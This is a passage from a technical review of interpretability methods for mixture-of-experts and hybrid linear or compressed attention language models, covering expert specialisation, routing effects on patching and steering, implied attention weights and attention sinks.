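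They measured how readable the individual entries of y are, meaning the vector that the layer adds to the residual stream. For each entry, GPT-5.6 Luna read the 20 passages where it was strongest, wrote a description and scored that description on 20 new passages. With r as that score and q as the score of a description borrowed from another entry, they computed

specificity = (r − q) / (1 − q).

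The dense model scored 0.375 and the MoE model 0.268. Replacing the entries with random directions in the same space gave 0.375 and 0.289, respectively. The MoE model's output was therefore no more readable than random directions, and somewhat less readable than the dense model's output. The gap between the two models may not be reliable, because the comparison used one trained copy of each and the scores varied a good deal between layers.

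This doesn't contradict Herbst and colleagues, who measured h inside each expert. Every expert in a standard MoE layer writes to all entries of y, so interpretable neurons can still produce an output whose entries are hard to interpret. Mankash and colleagues also trained a variant in which each expert writes to a single entry of its own, and its score rose to 0.523, but there is no evidence that frontier models use this new design. Routing alone therefore doesn't make the residual stream coordinates of an ordinary MoE model interpretable.

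Another study used a crosscoder, an SAE variant that Anthropic (2024) introduced, to test whether matched models learn the same features. A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text and computes one set of feature strengths. Each feature has two direction vectors, one to rebuild each model's activation. If the vector for one model is close to zero, the feature belongs only to the other.

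Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained a dense model and an MoE model, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on about a billion tokens of scientific papers, code and simple stories. They applied a crosscoder to the third layer, which explained about 87% of the variance in the activations. They classified 18,940 features (82%) as shared, 3,226 as specific to the dense model and 910 as specific to the MoE model.

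In a first attempt with a standard crosscoder, many features counted as shared even though their vectors in the two models were unrelated, with a cosine similarity near zero. The team took this to mean that the method overstates what the models have in common. That may be right, but the models came from separate training runs, so nothing would make the same concept point in the same direction in both. The team's improved version forced a subset of features to use the same direction in both models, so the high similarity within that subset is built in. Among the other features counted as shared, similarity was low, and some pairs of vectors pointed in opposite directions.

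The abstract also concludes that MoE models develop more specialised representations, but the results suggest the opposite, if anything. The MoE-only features were active on more tokens than the shared ones, and the dense-only features on fewer. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, found that features exclusive to one model tend to be polysemantic and active on many tokens, and attributed this to competition for limited space in the crosscoder. Some of the 910 may therefore be products of the method. Nobody inspected what the features represent, so the study is better evidence for a large common core of features than for any particular account of the differences.

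### Do sparse autoencoders still work?

An SAE trained on the residual stream needs no changes for an MoE model, because the stream is still one vector per token position. Lasy and colleagues trained SAEs on OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b and found that the features predicted the router's choices better than token statistics did, so the features keep information the model uses.

It is harder to tell whether these SAEs are as good as those for dense models. That would require training SAEs of equal size and sparsity on matched dense and MoE models, then testing their reconstruction and interpretability in the same way. Mankash and colleagues came close, but they trained SAEs only on their dense model and their new variant, not on the standard MoE.

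An SAE on the residual stream does lose the information about which expert wrote what, because it receives their outputs already summed. Bistras and Johnson (2026), in *The Router Already Knows*, tested whether this information helps in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which runs 8 of 128 experts. They gave each expert its own dictionary of 512 features and used only the dictionaries of the experts that ran. This explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs.

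An arrangement with the same number of features, organised by the expert's rank in the router's scores instead of its identity, explained 48.1%. Shuffling which dictionary belonged to which expert for each text lowered the figure to 38.7%. The advantage over the arrangement by rank was larger when the dictionaries had to predict an expert's output from its input (43.2% against 34.7%).

Part of this gain arises because each expert can write only within a quarter of the residual stream's dimensions, so knowing which expert ran already narrows down the possible outputs. The experiment covered one layer and a short training run of 10 million tokens, and it did not check whether humans could interpret the features. The results suggest that methods for studying the inside of an MoE layer should use the router's choices, even if residual stream methods can ignore them.

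### Current models lie outside the tested range

The table gives the routing sparsity, excluding shared experts, of the MoE models that Herbst and colleagues probed and of some larger ones. The figures for A.X K2, a South Korean model with 688 billion parameters, come from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

| Model | Experts run per token | Routing sparsity | Neurons probed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | yes |
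| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 of 64 | 0.125 | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 0.125 | yes |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 of 64 | 0.094 | yes |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 of 64 | 0.063 | yes |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 0.063 | yes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 128 | 0.031 | no |
| A.X K2 | 8 of 256 | 0.031 | no |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 10 of 512 | 0.020 | no |
| Kimi K3 | 16 of 896 | 0.018 | no |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 384 | 0.016 | no |

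Herbst and colleagues could not fit the largest models, such as DeepSeek-V3, into memory, but they expected their findings to hold there because those models "use similar degrees of sparse routing". The similarity is loose, since DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture as V3, runs 8 of 256 experts, half the lowest ratio they tested. K3 and V4-Pro are three and a half to four times sparser than anything in the study. If the trend is real and continues, these models' neurons should be cleaner still, but the trend could level off once most experts are narrowly specialized.

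Repeating the study on such models would take more data as well as more memory. With 5,000 tokens per concept, an average K3 expert would receive 89 of them, with 22 left for the test. The best score among K3's tens of thousands of experts would then mostly reflect luck.

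## What do experts specialise in, and can routing be explained?

Researchers cannot learn how routers behave by studying dense models such as GPT-2 small or Llama 3.1 8B, which have none. In an MoE model, the router determines which weights process a token, so a description of a circuit that omits the router is missing a step. Ideally, one sentence per expert would explain when the router picks it, but researchers disagree about what those sentences should say.

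### Rival accounts

The evidence is mixed on whether experts specialise by domain, with one for medicine and another for code, for example. The developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 reported that texts from different fields activate different sets of experts, and *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) found experts that mainly serve particular languages. Mixtral's developers looked for a link between experts and topics but saw no obvious pattern.

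A rival idea is that experts process individual tokens, responding to certain words or word classes whatever the context. This idea fits early layers best. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, put the word "apple" into an everyday text and a text about coding and ran both through gpt-oss-20b. The router chose mostly the same experts for the word in the first layer and increasingly different ones in later layers.

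Lasy and colleagues tested how well token identity explains routing. They predicted whether each expert would run on a token and averaged the F1 scores over experts. In layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b, the token alone gave 0.30, the token plus the previous token gave 0.36, and a classifier using SAE features gave 0.73. The gap was smaller in OLMoE (0.56 for the token, 0.74 for the features), so token identity explains routing better in the smaller model.

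Herbst and colleagues give experts narrow labels, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, which suggest a third answer, that each expert performs one specific task. Lasy and colleagues argue for a fourth, which they call superposed specialisation, in which an expert holds several largely unrelated specialities.

### Why an expert might hold unrelated specialities

Text contains far more fine-grained categories, or micro-domains, than a layer has experts, so each expert must handle several. If experts were domain specialists, the micro-domains sharing an expert would be related, such as anatomy and diseases. Lasy and colleagues give two reasons to expect them to be unrelated.

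One explanation for experts that handle unrelated topics is interference. Anatomy and diseases often come up together, so an expert that handled both would often have to do both jobs at once. C preprocessor directives and spices almost never come up together, so an expert can apply one transformation to the code and another to the cooking with little interference. This is the superposition argument applied to experts instead of neurons. It is compatible with the toy networks of Chaudhari and colleagues, where experts stored their features cleanly, because an expert can keep its features separate internally even when it receives an odd mixture of them.

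The other is load balancing. Developers usually add a training penalty for uneven use of experts, since otherwise a few experts would get nearly all the tokens. If a training batch covers only a few domains, the penalty pushes the router to spread each domain over all the experts, which works against domain specialists. OLMoE's batches had 4 million tokens and so probably contained thousands of documents on many subjects, which makes the argument look weaker there than Lasy and colleagues suggest. Balancing over very small batches may have a different effect, since Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite work by Qiu and colleagues (2025) in which it eliminated specialisation altogether.

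### Counting an expert's specialities

To test the idea, Lasy and colleagues needed to know which features bring an expert into play. An expert runs when its score beats the k-th highest score among the other experts, where k is the number that run per token. They called the gap between the two the routing margin and estimated how much each SAE feature adds to it. They then took these steps:

1. For each expert, they kept the 20 features that best distinguished tokens the expert processed from tokens it did not.
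2. A language model described each feature in words.
3. They grouped the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters and counted how many clusters the expert's 20 features fell into.

An expert with a single speciality would score 1. If features landed in clusters at random, the expected score would be 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6. The experts averaged 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE.

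So experts are far from specialising in a single topic, but their features are more related than a random set. A value of 1 is a harsh test of the domain account, since with 50 clusters a good medical expert's features could fall into several. The chance figure assumes clusters of equal size. Unequal clusters would lower it, bringing the measured counts closer to chance. The clusters also group features by topic, so two features that need the same operation, such as closing a bracket in code and in mathematics, could count as unrelated.

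In a second test, without SAEs, the team ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, including GitHub, arXiv and PubMed, through gpt-oss-20b. Some experts received far more tokens from one source than its share of the text would predict, but most received tokens from each source roughly in proportion to its share.

### Explaining the router in words

RouterInterp, the method that Lasy and colleagues built on this, takes an expert's 45 most useful features and collects passages where each feature is active and the expert runs, as well as passages where the feature is active but the expert does not. Claude Sonnet 5 writes one description from these passages. GPT-5.6 Luna then uses the description to judge 100 new passages, 15 of which contain tokens that the expert processed.

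The description of one expert in layer 12 of gpt-oss-20b lists bruises and other injuries, code and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

The table gives average F1 scores. The row for the label method of Herbst and colleagues comes from a rerun by Lasy and colleagues, who used their own scoring rules.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
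| Answering "yes" every time | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| List of the expert's 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Labels by the method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |

RouterInterp is the best of these, but its score of 0.49 is modest. With a slightly sparser SAE, which scored about the same, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64. This means that more than half of the passages that fitted the description were ones the expert had not processed, and the description missed about a third of the passages the expert had processed. The judge seems adequate, since on 150 examples from one layer, two human raters agreed with each other 81% of the time and with the model 86%.

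Part of the shortfall may come from the SAEs. They reconstruct layer 16 of gpt-oss-20b worst, and that layer is the only one tested where a probe on individual residual stream entries predicted routing better than the SAE features did (0.56 against 0.44).

### Can experts be both narrow and mixed?

Herbst and colleagues reported label scores above 0.8, but the same method scored 0.31 to 0.38 when Lasy and colleagues reran it. Most of this gap comes from differences in the test. Herbst and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so always answering "yes" would score 0.67, compared with 0.26 in the rerun. Their positives were also each expert's most extreme cases, whereas Lasy and colleagues drew positives from everything the expert processed and told the judge to reject mere overlap in tokens. On OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored exactly zero.

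A narrow label such as "LaTeX brackets" can't describe everything an expert does, at least in these models. The average OLMoE expert processes an eighth of all tokens, and LaTeX brackets make up far less than that. The label can still be correct about where an expert has its largest effect. An expert might process many kinds of tokens, have little effect on most of them, and change the output strongly for one kind.

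The two studies also differ in that RouterInterp describes an expert's inputs, while the bracket expert stood out for the tokens it promoted and received quite ordinary ones. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether the router groups tokens by similar meaning or by the similar processing they need. If it groups them by processing, an expert could look mixed by topic and still perform a single function.

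Much sparser models leave more room for narrow experts. An average expert in Kimi K3 processes under 2% of tokens, though that is still a lot of text for a single task. The number of experts alone doesn't determine how specialised they are. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) trained a small model with 1,024 single-neuron experts in each layer. They judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists and 65% to be moderately polysemantic.

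The path a token takes through several layers may be easier to interpret than a single expert. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (2026) traced about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens that passed through the same sequence of experts had related meanings. One group held cholesterol, sugar and words for fat in the other languages, and another held brand names. But even counting only the top expert in each of the nine layers, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths. Each path therefore covers very little text, and a catalogue of paths would be a poor summary of a model.

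### Experts that run on everything

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, asked whether some experts serve every domain. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, into nine domains and recorded the router's weights in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They then identified the experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, and called those with the highest and steadiest ranks the standing committee.

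In the layers listed, the committee had two to five members and received between 30% and 70.5% of the total routing weight. In layer 33 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, five of 128 experts received 67%. The sets of top experts for two domains overlapped by about 0.87 on average, where 1 means identical sets. Words such as "Which", "Suppose" and "the" went to committee members regardless of the subject, while technical terms were spread over many experts. DeepSeek-V2-Lite has a committee even though it has two shared experts meant to handle the general work.

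The team then disabled the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 0.39 to between 0.03 and 0.12 in the three layers it highlights, and the share of questions without an answer rose from 0.03 to more than a third. The team did not disable random or equally active experts for comparison. Removing the experts that receive most of a layer's routing weight would probably do damage whether or not they form a committee.

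Another weakness is that the measurement by default used the router's weights at the last token of each question. Prompts in a multiple-choice test usually end in the same way, which could make the routing look alike across subjects. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that in the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, an exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading, but the routing diverged once it began to write its answer. Discarding 20 of the 32 experts in the last two layers had little effect on the model's predictions of prompt text but substantially worsened its predictions of generated text. The committee study includes a supplementary run on web text, but its claims about reasoning would be better supported if it had recorded routing during long answers.

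Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick offer an explanation of specialisation that needs no specialists. The router's scores are a matrix P times the hidden state h, the residual stream vector after rescaling. For two tokens,

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖,

so tokens with similar hidden states must get similar scores. (They prove a tighter version that considers only the directions in which the data mostly vary.) Experts look specialised because the residual stream already groups similar tokens, and a committee would reflect whatever most tokens share. The reverse does not hold, since the router can ignore a difference between two hidden states.

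This is mildly good news for proxy research. If routing inherits its structure from the residual stream, knowing how dense models organise that stream should help somewhat in predicting it. But the details are likely to be hard to predict. The team fed written solutions to 30 competition problems through three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem written by two different AI models shared only about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems written by the same AI model.

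All of these studies examine finished models, whereas *Investigating Expert Semantic Specialization in Mixture-of-Expert Models* follows specialisation during training with a Semantic Specialization Index computed from SAE features. The index did not move in one direction during training, and it did not keep rising with model quality. The study suggests an optimal degree of specialisation. If so, more capable models need not have more specialised experts, and a small MoE proxy could be more or less specialised than its target.

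### When an intervention changes the route

Activation patching and steering both change the residual stream, which is the router's input, so they can change which experts run. Of the four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the top two run. The gap between the second and third scores is 1, so the same two experts run if every score changes by less than 0.5. *ReMoE* (2026) proves the equivalent rule for routing probabilities, that the selection stays the same if every probability changes by less than half the gap between the last expert selected and the first one left out.

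Now suppose the third score is 0.9. A tiny edit that raises it by 0.06 and lowers the second score by the same amount swaps the two experts, so about a quarter of the layer's output comes from an expert that was not running before.

For an MoE layer, the total effect of changing the input from x to x′ splits into two sums over the experts:

y′ − y = Σ gᵢ(x) [Eᵢ(x′) − Eᵢ(x)] + Σ [gᵢ(x′) − gᵢ(x)] Eᵢ(x′).

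The sum with Eᵢ(x′) − Eᵢ(x) gives the original experts' response to a new input. The sum with gᵢ(x′) − gᵢ(x) gives the effect of changing which experts run and how much each one counts. A dense MLP has only the first sum. In the iPhone and Windows example, a patch in layer 10 of an MoE model could give a high recovery score partly because it switched experts in layer 11. A researcher who had learned the method on Llama 3.1 8B would attribute the whole effect to the information in the patch.

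Many tokens seem to be close to the boundary. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, reports that a single training update to Qwen3-30B-A3B changed the top expert for roughly 10% of tokens. The update changed the weights rather than the activations, and the new top expert may already have been among the eight that run, but the result still suggests that routing changes easily.

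Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, applied four steering methods developed for dense models to Mixtral, with an average success rate of 9.5%. When they made Mixtral keep the experts it had chosen without steering, the rate rose to 51.8% with the same edits.

Mixtral may be an extreme case because it runs only two experts per token, so one swap replaces half of them. In Kimi K3, a swap replaces one of 16, usually one with a small weight. But K3 has far more experts that could be close to the boundary, so the size of the problem is hard to guess.

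RARE, their remedy, removes the part of the steering direction that would change the router's scores. If R is the router's matrix, the method keeps only the part of the direction u for which Ru = 0, so the scores in that layer stay exactly the same. The router in gpt-oss-120b computes 128 scores from a vector of 2,880 entries, so at least 2,752 independent directions have no effect on it. Later layers still transform the edit in ways that may change their own routers' scores, so RARE also corrects the input to selected later routers, using a stored run without steering. Across six MoE models, it raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 41.0% to 58.6%. The Mixtral comparison is better evidence about routing because it changed only whether the model kept its original experts.

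In the opposite experiment, Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026, *What MoE Routing Controls*) left the activations alone and changed only the route, by raising the router's scores for chosen experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recorded which experts process a colon in clock times, then forced a colon in Python code, where a data type would normally follow, onto the same path. The share of digits in the continuation rose from 0.087 to 0.792, compared with 0.018 for a random path. Forcing only the first token onto the path gave 0.21, which suggests that digits already generated make further digits more likely.

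Topics were harder to control. A path built from Chinese words about religion made English religious words 7.1 times as likely as a random path did, but their total probability was still below 1% and the generated text hardly changed. The intervention also gave the forced expert a weight of about 0.96, while the top expert normally has about 0.42. At 0.42 the religion effect was smaller but still present, and at 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, it was gone.

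It is sensible to run every patch twice, once with routing free to change and once with the original experts and weights held fixed, because the difference between the two results is the router's share of the effect. That share will probably vary between models, as the effect of forced paths did. The forced-path effect was 3.2 times that of a random path for religion in Qwen1.5-MoE, and absent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Athmaram and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek's shared experts and finely divided routing leave no single expert with enough influence. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 also have shared experts.

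## What becomes of the attention head in hybrid designs?

Routing changes a layer's MLP. Many frontier-class open models have also redesigned its attention, which may invalidate a different set of findings.

Much of what researchers know about attention heads comes from reading attention patterns. A head's attention pattern is a table with one row per token. Each row holds the softmax weights the head gives to that token and every earlier one. Researchers use this table to recognise previous-token heads, for example. They also edit it, as Dotsinski and colleagues did when they boosted two heads in GPT-2 small.

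Some of the newer designs keep this table, some blur it, and linear attention removes it.

### One prompt in two kinds of layer

In the five-token example prompt "The cat chased mice today", each token has a made-up key of two numbers and a made-up value of one number. The last token, "today", has the query (0, 1), which matches nouns.

A softmax head compares this query with each key, which gives scores of 0, 1, 0, 0.8 and 0. It exponentiates the scores, then divides each result by the sum of the results to get the weights. A real head also divides the scores by a constant before exponentiating them. The output is the weighted sum of the values, 2.94.

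A linear layer with the delta rule keeps a state S of fixed size and updates it at every token:

S_t = S_(t−1) + (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ.

The product S_(t−1) k_t is the value that the state currently returns for the key k_t. The update computes the difference between this value and the new value v_t, and uses it to correct the state along that key. The layer multiplies the state by the query to produce its output.

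| Token | Key | Value | Softmax weight, read from "today" | Linear state after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.126 | (1, 0) |
| cat | (0, 1) | 2 | 0.342 | (1, 2) |
| chased | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.126 | (3, 2) |
| mice | (0.6, 0.8) | 4 | 0.280 | (3.36, 2.48) |
| today | (1, 0) | 5 | 0.126 | (5, 2.48) |

The linear layer outputs 2.48. The softmax row shows that the head drew mostly on "cat" and "mice", but the final state, (5, 2.48), doesn't show which tokens contributed because it has no per-token entries. "Chased" has the same key as "The" and completely overwrote it, so the state would be the same if "The" had a value of 9.

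Kimi K3's linear layers use a refinement called Kimi Delta Attention. According to the SGLang project's walkthrough of Kimi K3, each head has a state of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text. For each token, the model computes a write strength β, which lets it partially overwrite an old value, and a gate, which shrinks the old state before the write. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that the gate has a separate number for each of the 128 key dimensions, so a head can forget some faster than others. Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3.5, uses a single number to shrink the whole state.

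Of K3's 93 layers, 24 still compute softmax weights. SemiAnalysis reports from the model's configuration file that these are every fourth layer from 4 to 92, plus layer 93. With 96 heads per layer, 2,304 of K3's 8,928 heads, or about a quarter, have an attention pattern that researchers could examine.

Even those 24 layers differ from the ones in the usual proxies, because K3 has no explicit position encoding. Its linear layers reflect distance because older writes have decayed more. The softmax layers can get positional information only from what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream. A previous-token head in layer 4 would therefore depend on layers 1 to 3 for position, whereas in Llama 3.1 8B the attention mechanism itself encodes it.

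### Recovering weights from a linear layer

The output of a linear layer is still a weighted sum of the values, and a researcher can compute the weights by starting with the query and working backwards from the newest token to the oldest. Each token's weight is the dot product of its key and the current query. The researcher then subtracts that weight times the key from the query before moving to the previous token.

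In the example, "today" gets 0 and "mice" gets 0.8, which leaves a query of (−0.48, 0.36). "Chased" then gets −0.48, "cat" gets 0.36 and "The" gets 0. Multiplying these by the values and adding the results gives 0.8 × 4 − 0.48 × 3 + 0.36 × 2 = 2.48, as before.

These implied weights are exact, but unlike softmax weights, they include a negative value and sum to 0.68. A rule such as "call it a previous-token head if more than half its attention goes one position back" needs a new definition for weights that can cancel and don't sum to 1.

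The token weights also depend on each other differently than in a softmax head. Suppose the layer skips the update for "chased". Subtracting that token's contribution of −1.44 from the output would give 3.92, but the true result is 3.44. Without "chased", nothing overwrites "The" before the layer reads "mice", so the weight on "The" goes from 0 to −0.48. In a softmax head, removing a token scales up all the other weights by the same factor, so a token with almost no weight still has almost none.

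The same procedure works for Kimi Delta Attention, with the gate and the write strength included at each step. It still gives one number per head for each pair of tokens, because the gate acts on the keys, not the values. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the single-number gates in Gated DeltaNet factor out of the calculation. The implied weights in Qwen3.5 therefore split into a factor for age and a factor for overwriting. Those in K3 don't, so they will be harder to interpret. K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention, as do recent models from Upstage, Z.ai and inclusionAI that the paper cites.

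The idea of implied weights is older than these models. Ali and colleagues derived them for the core of Mamba, a state-space design that also keeps a fixed-size state. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) added the surrounding parts of the layer, such as activations, short convolutions and normalisation, and reported better interpretability results on images and text than without them. *Differential Mamba* (2025) notes that researchers have extended the approach to RWKV and Griffin, two other designs with a fixed-size state.

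This work predates Kimi Delta Attention, so its test results are not direct evidence about K3. The lesson about surrounding parts probably still applies, since K3's linear layers also contain convolutions and an output gate. Every query needs its own backward pass through the earlier tokens, so the work to compute a full table grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention was meant to avoid this growth, but the computation is feasible for a prompt of a few hundred tokens.

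### Designs that keep the pattern

Multi-head latent attention saves memory while keeping softmax. DeepSeek-R1 uses it throughout, and K3 uses a version of it in its 24 softmax layers. A standard model stores a separate key and value for each head at every position. A latent-attention layer compresses the residual stream vector x into one shorter vector c, stores only that, and computes every head's key and value from it:

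c = norm(Wx), k_h = U_h c, v_h = V_h c.

DeepSeek's version also gives each key a small position part, computed directly from x. K3 leaves that part out.

Each head still produces a row of positive weights, so methods that read or edit attention patterns work unchanged. Patching needs a little more care because replacing c at one position changes the keys and values of every head in the layer. Isolating one head requires patching k_h or v_h, after the layer has expanded c.

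It is less clear whether the shared vector changes which heads a model learns. In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) trained a 24-layer latent-attention model with 114 million parameters on web text, code and mathematics, then fine-tuned it on simple children's stories. They scored its 192 heads on 50 story passages of 64 tokens each and classed five as induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to whatever followed it. All five were in layer 12, whereas earlier work on standard attention had found such heads spread over several layers.

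They suggest that induction heads cluster together because keys and values come from the same compressed vector. This doesn't obviously follow, since each layer computes its own compressed vector and a head in layer 11 could use that layer's just as well. The heads were also weak examples, putting only 19–25% of their attention on the position after a match, while the best previous-token heads in the same model scored above 94%.

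The team trained one copy of the model and no matched copy with standard attention, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot distinguish the effect of the design from chance. DeepSeek-V3 is also more than 5,800 times larger than their model. The result is therefore little more than a hypothesis to test on larger models.

Their probing results have the same limits but are more informative about what c contains. At layer 12, a probe could tell whether a token referred to a character with 95.5% accuracy from either c or the residual stream. Using c instead of the residual stream lowered accuracy from 96.5% to 73.4% for the exact token, and from 37.2% to 21.7% for position, divided into 16 bins. Chance for position is 6.25%, so c still held a fair amount of position information, although S and colleagues conclude that the compressed vector holds content and discards position.

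Sliding-window attention is the simplest change. A head still applies softmax, but only to the most recent tokens, 128 of them in half the layers of gpt-oss. The attention pattern can be interpreted as usual within the window, but the weights outside it are zero by design, so researchers can't infer anything about what the model learned from the fact that a head in these layers never attends 200 tokens back.

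Stacked window layers can in principle relay information much further than one window, but evidence from *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* suggests that this matters little in practice. The model has a window branch in every layer, so rebuilding the stored keys and values exactly would mean reprocessing one window of tokens per layer. DeepSeek reprocessed only one window in total and lost almost no performance. However, the model also has global attention, so it depends less on relaying information through window layers.

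### Compressed attention

DeepSeek-V4 keeps softmax but applies it to blocks of tokens. Its compressed sparse attention works in three steps, according to the *DeepSeek-V4* report:

1. The layer merges every four positions into one vector, a weighted mix of those four and the four before them.
2. A small scoring network, the indexer, compares the current token with all the merged vectors and keeps the best. V4-Flash keeps 512 and V4-Pro keeps 1,024, the latter figure from Lockwood, in *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.
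3. Each head applies softmax to the vectors it kept, together with unmerged entries for the most recent tokens. Each merged vector serves as both key and value.

Heavily compressed attention merges 128 positions at a time and skips the selection step. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* reports that 21 of V4-Flash's 41 layers with global attention use the sparse form and the other 20 use the heavily compressed form.

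A head in these layers produces a row of weights, but beyond the recent window each weight belongs to a block of tokens. That weight can still be split among the block's tokens, because the merged vector is a sum over them. However, the layer computes separate mixing weights for each entry of the vector, so no single number describes how much the head attends to a token. For example, if a block has a weight of 0.5, and a token in it has mixing weights of 0.9 for one entry and 0.1 for another, the token's effective weight is 0.45 for the first entry and 0.05 for the second. The length of the vector that the token contributes to the output is a reasonable substitute.

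In the heavy form, a head matches its query against a blend of 128 tokens from a distant block, so it cannot pick out any one of them.

Much of this machinery has no effect on short prompts. A token can attend only to complete blocks before its own, so on a prompt of up to 128 tokens the heavy form has no blocks to attend to and the layer acts as a sliding-window layer. The sparse form in V4-Flash keeps every block until a prompt passes roughly 2,000 tokens. Most published head studies use prompts of a few dozen tokens, so repeating one on V4-Flash would give fairly ordinary-looking patterns that show only how the model handles nearby text.

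Block selection also causes the same kind of problem as routing in an MoE layer, because a patch can change which blocks the indexer keeps. The remedy is also to run the patch twice, once with the selection free to change and once with it frozen.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* goes further in sharing work between layers. Some of its layers reuse an earlier layer's merged keys and values, and some also reuse its selection. In the upper 20 of its 40 layers, the global keys and values come from the residual stream after layer 20. If a researcher patches the residual stream at an early token after layer 30, the patch can reach later tokens only through the sliding windows, whereas in Llama it could reach them through the attention of every remaining layer. If the early token is far away, the patch will show no effect, and the researcher might conclude that the information at that token doesn't matter,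 when the model had already read it in an earlier layer.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

In ordinary transformers, many heads put a large share of their weight on one token, often the first in the text, regardless of what that token is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The usual explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so a head with no useful token to attend to puts its weight where it has little effect. Sink tokens tend to carry massive activations, a handful of residual stream entries orders of magnitude larger than the rest. In a softmax-only model, these activations stay large through most of the middle layers.

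Hybrid models have both attention sinks and massive activations, but the activations follow a different pattern across layers. In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied five kinds of linear attention in models of 340 million and 1.3 billion parameters, with one softmax layer in every 12. They tracked the sink token through the layers on 500 texts. Its activation peaked immediately before a softmax layer in over 99% of cases, and in the models they traced it then fell.

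The spike had three stages, at least in the 1.3-billion-parameter model where the researchers followed one entry closely. Layer 11 wrote a huge value at the sink token, the heads of softmax layer 12 put a disproportionate share of their weight on that token, and layer 12 then added an opposite value that largely cancelled the first. The researchers also trained models from scratch with a single softmax layer placed early, in the middle or late, and the spike moved with that layer. This fits the usual explanation of sinks, since a linear layer's weights don't have to add up to a fixed total.

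The spikes join up as the share of softmax layers rises. In the 1.3-billion-parameter Gated DeltaNet model, the activation between two spikes averaged 18% of the smaller spike when one layer in 12 was softmax, 27% at one in six, and 78% at one in three. K3 and Qwen3.5 have about one in four, which is between the last two ratios, where the pattern changes most. Su and colleagues found the same spikes and plateaus in 12 released models of up to 397 billion parameters. The 12 included Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, K3's smaller predecessor, but not K3 itself.

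When the team removed the spikes by setting the four largest entries at the first token to zero before each softmax layer in six small models, average accuracy over ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%. Retrieval declined most, with the score on one test of finding facts in a long text falling from 36.9% to 4.3%, while the score on a test of physical common sense fell only from 70.1% to 66.8%. In two of the models, the team also tried deleting four random entries instead, and performance stayed near normal, so the damage came from removing the largest entries in particular.

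Developers are also changing softmax layers in ways that affect sinks. K3 and Qwen3.5 add an output gate to these layers, which lets the model reduce a head's output directly. Earlier researchers reported that such gates can eliminate massive activations in softmax-only models. In the hybrids that Su and colleagues trained, a gate greatly reduced these activations but did not eliminate them.

DeepSeek-V4 instead gives each head a learned sink score, which adds a constant to the softmax denominator. In the softmax example above, the exponentiated scores add up to 7.94. A sink score of 3 would add 20.1 to that, and the five weights would then sum to 0.28 instead of one. The row total then shows how active the head is at this token, and a researcher who rescales each row to one out of habit would lose this information.

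Interpretability researchers often leave out the first token when they train SAEs or compute steering directions, because its huge entries swamp everything else. In a hybrid, the size of this effect depends on the distance to the next softmax layer. A difference between layers 3 and 5 of K3 could therefore come from the build-up to layer 4 rather than from a change in content.

### What still runs

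Every head in these designs, including linear ones, still computes a vector that the layer adds to the residual stream, so methods that work on this vector carry over. A researcher can delete a head, patch in its output from another prompt, or apply the logit lens to its output. In gated layers, these methods apply to the vector after the gate.

Methods that depend on the table of weights are the ones in trouble.

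| Method | Latent and sliding-window heads | Linear heads | Compressed heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete or patch a head's output | runs | runs | runs |
| Read which tokens a head uses | runs, within the window | compute implied weights | measure each token's contribution vector |
| Block one token | set its weight to zero | skip its state update | remove it from its blocks and merge again |
| Find attention sinks | read the weights | look at the next softmax layer | read the row total and the sink score |

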